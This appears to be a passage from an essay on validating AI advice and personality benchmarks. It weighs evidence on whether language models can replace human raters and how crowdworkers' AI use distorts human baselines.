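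This finding supports STAR's decision to score advice instead of self-descriptions, but STAR still groups its dilemmas into traits that psychologists found in people, and those traits may not transfer to models. Raters checked the dilemmas against their statements, but that check couldn't show whether the statements belong together in models. For example, acting on a sudden urge and frequently changing plans both count as impulsive in people, but a model that recommends one might not recommend the other. Designers could test whether models that give impulsive advice on one group of statements also do so on the others. If they don't, a model's average impulsiveness score has little meaning.

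### Narrow claims and wider ones

Designers can reply that their benchmark makes a deliberately narrow claim. STAR covers four of the 15 traits in the framework it draws on, and the models it tests answer a single message and are told to pick a side. It can report that the models' recommendations in these dilemmas differ from these raters' choices without claiming that a chatbot has a personality. Sühr and colleagues accept a similar defence of benchmarks in general, that a benchmark used as a contest between models on a fixed task can drive progress even if nobody knows what trait it measures.

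This is a good reply as long as the claim stays narrow. It is harder to defend when the score is called "empathy", because most readers will assume that the score applies to other conversations. Even a narrow claim usually covers more than the ten people who happened to rate each item, so it still needs error bars that account for differences between raters.

The evidence needed for a wider claim depends on how the claim goes beyond the original study.

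| Wider claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| People in several countries prefer this advice | Fresh raters from each country, separate results for each, and a check that the items mean the same thing there |
| Model A gives more empathetic advice than model B | Several raters who each judge both models on many items, and the same ranking on items by new writers |
| The result holds for advice at work | New dilemmas and human ratings from that setting, scored by rules fixed in advance |
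| The model has a general tendency towards empathy | Scores that survive irrelevant changes of format and predict behaviour in several quite different tasks |

Sühr and colleagues add that a good test should be one that a false claim would probably fail. A correlation between two empathy benchmarks is a fairly weak test, since newer and larger models may do better on both for unrelated reasons. A stronger test would check whether models with high scores notice an unmentioned worry in a long conversation about something else, while equally capable models with low scores miss it.

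Taubenfeld and colleagues cite research suggesting that models' tendencies persist in longer interactions. STAR could test this directly by placing some of its dilemmas late in long conversations, collecting new human choices for that version, and checking whether the gaps between models and people remain.

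## Can language models stand in for crowd raters?

New raters, new items and separate panels for each country cost money, so designers have a reason to use a language model as the rater instead. This is easiest to justify when the model applies clear instructions to many replies, and harder when the job is to find faulty items or record what people think.

### The case for replacement

Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025), in *HumanAgencyBench*, measured whether chatbots support people's control over their own lives, for example by leaving important decisions to the user. They sent 3,000 simulated messages to each of 25 models and used OpenAI's o3 to score the 75,000 replies. Each reply started at 10 points and lost points for faults listed in a rubric. Collecting five human ratings per reply instead would have required 375,000 ratings.

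These scores were very consistent, with agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) of 0.91 across three wordings of the rubric's introduction and 0.90 across three orderings of the deductions. Three other language models scored the replies of 20 of the chatbots and ranked the chatbots in nearly the same order.

To compare o3 with people, the researchers had 468 Prolific workers rate 900 of the replies, about five ratings per reply. Alpha was 0.583 between o3 and the mean human score, but only 0.320 between each person and the mean of the others. The researchers also read some of the replies on which o3 and the workers disagreed, and tended to agree with o3. But they had written the rubric that o3 was applying, which weakens this evidence.

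In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) took one yes-or-no labelling task, such as whether a text concerns taxes, from each of 14 political science studies. The three researchers, all PhD students, and 13 language models labelled the same 100 texts per task using the same instructions.

In the seven tasks on which people agreed most, agreement (alpha) averaged 0.61 between people and, excluding the oldest model, ranged from 0.47 to 0.64 between people and each model. In the other seven tasks, it averaged 0.28 between people and ranged from 0.29 to 0.44 between people and the same models. The models also matched people less often on texts that people disagreed about. In the seven higher-agreement tasks, they matched one researcher's label about 89% of the time when the other two researchers agreed with each other, and 66% of the time when those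 two disagreed.

Some of this disagreement came from the instructions. When the researchers rewrote the rules for one task, agreement between people rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and most of the newer models improved too. A designer should check the instructions before attributing a disagreement between a model and people to the model.

Nakamura and colleagues also recruited 165 crowdworkers, who agreed with the researchers less than the models did. This is good evidence that current models can replace crowdworkers in simple classification. It is weaker evidence about expert teams, because the three researchers did no joint training and a trained team would probably agree more. GPT-5.5 helped write the instructions, which might have suited the models, but the main findings held for three studies with their original, more detailed instructions.

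### Why an average favours a steady rater

A rater's scores can match an average well just because they have little random variation. Suppose the empathy of chatbot replies has a variance of 0.40, and each person's ratings add unrelated variance of 0.50. A model's ratings add only 0.20, but this comes from a consistent bias, such as scoring long replies higher.

The variance is then 0.90 for one person's ratings, 0.60 for the model's and 0.50 for the average of five people. Any two of these sets of ratings share only the empathy of the replies, so their correlation is 0.40 divided by the square root of the product of their variances.

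| | Correlation with one other person | Correlation with the average of five others |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| Model | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| Average of five people | 0.60 | 0.80 |

The model beats an individual in both columns, but running it again would repeat its quirk, while averaging more people reduces the effect of each person's quirks. The model does as well as the average of two and a half people (0.50 / 2.5 = 0.20), so a panel of three would do better. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) reports a similar result with real ratings. A GPT-5 judge matched the group average better than 29 of 36 individuals did, but only about as well as the average of two randomly chosen people.

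Some comparisons are also unequal. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) compared a model with the mean of 16 experts, but compared the experts only with each other, in pairs. In the table, an ordinary person correlates 0.60 with an average and 0.44 with another individual, so this method would make even an ordinary person appear to agree with people better than people agree with each other.

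Sturgeon and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing each worker with the mean of the others, though their result could still be largely due to o3's consistency. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) compared only individual raters with each other, and the model agreed with a person slightly less (kappa 0.71) than two people agreed with each other (0.76).

Agreement also depends on the construct. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), model and human ratings of the same replies correlated at 0.60 for guardedness but only 0.14 for deference. Good agreement on one trait is therefore little reason to trust model ratings of another.

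### Can models find wrong labels?

A rater checking a benchmark's labels has to find the few that are wrong. Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, tested how well language models do this on grammar benchmarks. These benchmarks consist of minimal pairs, which are two sentences that differ in one grammatical respect, such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps". A model under test gets a pair right if it assigns a higher probability to the sentence the designers meant to be acceptable.

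About 20 crowdworkers had judged each of 348 English pairs, and 12 native speakers had judged each of 1,693 pairs in Quebec French. Tang and Qu classed a pair as "label not supported" if half or fewer of its judges chose the intended sentence. This applied to 19 English pairs (5.5%) and 112 French ones (6.6%). The labels on these pairs aren't necessarily wrong, since judges may speak different dialects.

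To estimate how many human judges a model is equivalent to, Tang and Qu shuffled each pair's judges 1,000 times. Each time, they formed panels from the first judge, the first three and the first five. A panel flagged a pair if most of its members rejected the intended sentence. The judges outside the panels determined which labels were actually unsupported.

Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Luna then checked the same pairs in two formats. In the forced-choice format, they picked the better sentence of each pair. In the rating format, they scored each sentence separately from 1 to 5, and a pair was flagged if the intended sentence did not score higher than the other. The table gives the English results.

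| Rater | Agreement with the remaining judges | Unsupported labels found | Share of flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 87% | 47% | 16% |
| Three people | 92% | 46% | 26% |
| Five people | 93% | 44% | 32% |
| Models, forced choice | 94–95% | 9–20% | 21–36% |
| Models, separate ratings | 81–90% | 38–52% | 9–19% |

When the models made forced choices, they agreed with the remaining judges more often than five people did, but found fewer than half as many unsupported labels as one person. When they gave separate ratings, they found about as many as a person, but also flagged many good pairs.

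The F1 score combines the last two columns. The best model scored 0.25, close to one person (0.24) and below three people (0.33). With only 19 unsupported English labels, the gap between the model and three people could be due to chance. The forced-choice models did better in French, where they found 38–46% of unsupported labels and one person found 50%. Three people still had a higher F1 score than any model.

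### Why high agreement can hide missed errors

When most of a benchmark's labels are right, a language model can agree with nearly all of them and still miss many of the errors. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items, 50 of them mislabelled.

| Rater | Wrong labels found (of 50) | Good labels flagged (of 950) | Agreement with the correct verdict | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 95% | 0 |
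| Model | 10 | 19 | 94% | 0.22 |
| Person | 25 | 95 | 88% | 0.24 |

The rater who approves every label has the highest agreement but finds no errors. Good labels outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1, so wrongly flagging 1% of the good labels lowers agreement as much as missing 19% of the wrong ones. Kappa is zero for the rater who approves everything, but it is nearly the same for the model and the person, even though the person finds two and a half times as many errors.

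The person finds more errors, but a larger share of the model's flags are correct. A designer who reviews every flag would read 120 items to find 25 errors using the person's flags, and 29 items to find 10 using the model's. To choose between them, the designer needs to know what share of the wrong labels each one finds, and measuring that takes some human ratings.

### How filtering with a model changes scores

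A model's false alarms can also bias a benchmark if designers delete every flagged item. Tang and Qu tested ten open language models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, on the English and French pairs. They chose Gemini's separate ratings, which had the best F1 score in English, as their main filter. Among pairs whose labels people supported, the tested models scored 18.9 percentage points lower on those the filter flagged than on those it accepted (95% interval 15.8 to 22.1).

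Difficult pairs might attract objections from any rater, which explains part of the gap. Pairs flagged by one person were 13.7 points harder for the tested models, and pairs flagged by a majority of three people were 21.7 points harder. But in forced choice, the models flagged about as many pairs as three people did, and the pairs the models flagged were 27 to 30 points harder.

In one French pair about a painter's materials, 11 of the 12 native speakers preferred "matériaux" to "médiums". But every model used as a checker flagged the pair in both formats, and only two of the ten tested models got it right. Tang and Qu suggest that the checkers and the tested models share such preferences because they learn from similar text. This seems plausible, but the study did not test it.

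Deleting every pair that the main filter flagged raised the tested models' average accuracy by 5.6 points, while deleting the same number at random made no difference. In French, the filter removed 426 pairs, although people supported the labels of 341 of them, and it kept 27 of the 112 pairs whose labels people did not support. Every tested model scored higher on the resulting French version than on one filtered by people, by 3.4 points on average. In English, where the filter removed only 31 pairs, the models' average was the same on both versions.

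At most two of the 45 pairs of tested models swapped places in the ranking, so the bias matters little for choosing between models. It does matter for judging how close a model is to human performance.

Tang and Qu repeated the test on 756 Dutch pairs, with the prompts, filter and success criteria set in advance. The tested models again scored lower on the pairs flagged by the main filter, by 13.4 points, and removing those pairs raised accuracy by 1.6 points more than removing pairs at random. This is good evidence that the effect is not limited to one language. However, model and human filtering gave about the same average accuracy in Dutch, so using a model instead of people caused extra inflation only in French.

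The tested models are also much smaller than today's leading ones, and grammar is a narrow subject. Still, advice benchmarks could have the same problem. If chatbots share a tendency to recommend caution, a model that checks dilemmas might reject those in which people prefer the bolder choice, and the benchmark would then fail to detect the tendency.

### Severity, questions and categories

Agreement figures also combine several ways in which raters can differ. A Rasch model separates them. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, used one to compare language models with people who had rated social media comments for hate speech. Each comment came with ten questions, ranging from its general sentiment to whether it called for genocide. The model's formula is:

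log(p<sub>k</sub> / p<sub>k−1</sub>) = θ − δ − α − τ<sub>k</sub>

Here p<sub>k</sub> is the probability that a rater chooses category k, such as "strongly agree", and p<sub>k−1</sub> is the probability that they choose the category just below it. θ is the comment's hatefulness, and δ is how hateful a comment must be before raters tend to endorse that question. α is the rater's severity, and τ<sub>k</sub> is the extra difficulty of reaching category k.

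If the four terms give 2 − 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, the rater is equally likely to choose either category. For a rater whose severity is −0.5 instead of 0.5, the total is 1, so the odds of choosing the more hateful category are about 2.7 to 1. In this model, a more severe rater is therefore less likely to call a comment hateful.

All nine language models in the main comparison were less severe than the median person, meaning they called comments hateful more readily. Their severity also varied by question: they applied the overall label "hate speech" more readily than their general severity predicted, but were mostly less ready to say that a comment involved dehumanisation, violence or genocide. Correcting each model by a single number would therefore improve its answers to some questions and worsen others.

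The models also used some answer categories inconsistently. "Strongly agree" should require a more hateful comment than "agree", but the thresholds between categories were out of order for the questions on dehumanisation, violence and genocide. The models still agreed with each other fairly well, with an alpha of 0.758 for violence. Human ratings also had problems with these categories, since researchers had already merged them for all three questions to make the human scale work better.

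Reversing the order of the questions made the four least capable of the nine models significantly more severe raters. All nine also called comments about Muslims hateful more readily than their general severity predicted. Even so, a scale built only from the models' answers ranked comments much as the human scale did, with a correlation of 0.92. For this kind of task, the models look good enough for ranking comments but not for deciding which ones count as hateful.

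Fixed cut-offs were a problem in Aquilina and colleagues' study of distress in Reddit posts. When a community's own members saw little or no distress in a post, the open models tested were right only 31–44% of the time, mostly because they overestimated it. Human outsiders were about as likely to overestimate distress (18%) as to underestimate it (19%). GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also overestimated distress in mild cases, but Claude Opus 4 was less prone to this, so designers need to check the specific model they plan to use.

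### Answers that models leave out

If designers want to know how opinions are distributed, a model must reproduce unusual answers as well as typical ones. In *Can Large Language Model–Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?*, Song and Hong (2026) asked one language model to answer a Korean survey of digital skills as 1,300 invented people, who matched the adult population in age, education, region and sex.

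The model's answers for invented people were highly consistent (Cronbach's alpha of about 0.94), but only 0.2–0.3% of them were in the lowest skill category, compared with 13.7–21.5% of real people's answers. Among those aged 60 or over with at most a primary education, 86% of real people gave the lowest answer to every question about computers, while none of the invented people did.

Song and Hong tried removing an instruction to avoid stereotypes, reversing the categories and adding details about each person's access to technology, but none of these changes restored the missing answers. A designer who trusted the simulated data would have merged the two lowest categories and lost a distinction that real people need. The model's high consistency did not reveal this problem. The study used only one model, so another might do better.

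Using many models doesn't guarantee a wider range of opinions. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three examiners marked Thai law essays. The regulations left one point open, and one examiner interpreted it differently from the other two. None of the 26 language models adopted that examiner's interpretation. If the majority is right, the models' agreement is an advantage, but if both interpretations are defensible, it hides a real dispute.

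### Crowdworkers who use AI

Crowdworkers can ask a chatbot for the answer, so paying people doesn't guarantee human ratings. The best direct evidence suggests this is rare on Prolific. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, obtained the ChatGPT histories and Prolific records of 408 people who used ChatGPT at least weekly. The records covered 712,930 submissions from December 2022 to February 2026.

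About 68% of these workers had used ChatGPT for a study at least once, but it had contributed to only 1% of submissions. Twenty-one workers accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions, or about 217 each. Roughly half of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or other bounded answers, so the problem extends beyond written answers.

The true rate could be higher, because three-quarters of the workers also used other AI services and the researchers didn't collect those histories. It could also be lower, because the sample included no Prolific workers who rarely use ChatGPT.

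AI use can be much more common on other platforms and tasks. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same five-minute survey about drones on Prolific and Amazon's Mechanical Turk in mid-2025. Based on copying and pasting and on what participants admitted, they suspected AI use in 8% of participants on Prolific and 84% on Mechanical Turk. The difference is very large, though each group had only about 50 people and they had no proof of who had used AI.

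Raters who use AI to answer can distort a comparison between people and models. Suppose people split evenly on whether to help a friend in an advice dilemma, while a chatbot always recommends helping. If 1% of raters copy the chatbot, the share of raters who recommend helping rises from 50% to 50.5%. If 30% copy it, the share rises to 65%, and the measured gap between people and the model shrinks from 50 percentage points to 35.

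Fully automated respondents are a separate risk. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent that passed 99.8% of data quality checks, including logic puzzles. This result shows that such agents can pass as people, but not how often people use them in paid studies.

Sehgal and colleagues cite an estimate that agents make up no more than 1% of respondents on most platforms. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports Westwood's objection that Prolific has a financial stake in that research and has not let outsiders test its detector. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, however, reports that between 6% and 41% of participants failed its AI tests, depending on the platform, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person.

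Designers have several safeguards, none of them sufficient for ratings:

- **Instructions.** Prolific's *How do I prevent AI generated responses in my study?* cites research in which telling people not to use AI, and explaining why, cut its use from 10.9% to 7.1%.
- **Blocking copy and paste.** When Xu and Malkin did this on Mechanical Turk, they still suspected AI use in at least 27.5% of participants, and 29.4% gave very poor answers, such as "yes" to an open question.
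- **Tracking behaviour.** Prolific's check for AI-assisted answers looks for signs such as pasting and switching tabs, but it covers only open-ended questions.
- **Identity checks.** Prolific asks participants for live video selfies without warning. This can catch a fake account, but not a real person who consults a chatbot.
- **Screening in two stages.** Celebi, Exley and colleagues (2026), in *The Collection of High-Quality Online Data*, suggest running a broad first study and inviting back only people who gave good data. The people who remain may be less typical of the population.

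How often a detector's flags are correct also depends on how common AI use is. Prolific's *Authenticity checks* reports that 98.7% of the answers its check flagged were AI-assisted, and that it wrongly flagged 0.6% of genuine answers. If both figures come from one test, at least 31% of the answers in that test must have been AI-assisted. If only 1% were, about 37% of the flagged answers would be genuine at the same 0.6% rate, even if the check caught every assisted answer.

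Withholding payment currently does little to deter AI use. In Sehgal and colleagues' data, researchers had approved or rejected 60 AI-assisted submissions in studies with a confirmed ban on AI, and they paid for all 60. Since a few workers account for most of the AI use, platforms could look for repeated use across studies, which a single benchmark team cannot see.

### Which jobs to give to models

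The evidence best supports using models to score large numbers of replies against a clear rubric, especially when designers want to rank the systems that wrote them. People should rate a sample first, including mild and borderline cases, to show whether the model is too harsh or too lenient. If the score has a fixed cut-off, designers should set it from these human ratings and recheck it whenever they change the model or the topic.

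Models can also help to check items, but people should make the final decisions. Nakamura and colleagues suggest having several models label the same texts and sending those on which they disagree to people, which is an efficient way to find ambiguous items and unclear instructions. This can't find errors that all the models share, so people also need to check a random sample of the items on which the models agree. In the example with 1,000 items, 40 wrong labels remain among the 971 that the model did not flag, so a random sample of 100 of those items would contain about four wrong labels.

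People should review flagged items before anyone deletes them, because some will be good items that models do badly on. For a small benchmark, three people per item may be simpler and safer than a model followed by human review.

Language models should not supply the answers that a benchmark treats as human. If STAR had used a chatbot's answers about which action people prefer, it would have measured how closely other chatbots agree with that chatbot. Designers can still use models to test the instructions before paying for human ratings, as long as nobody counts the models' answers as human ones.
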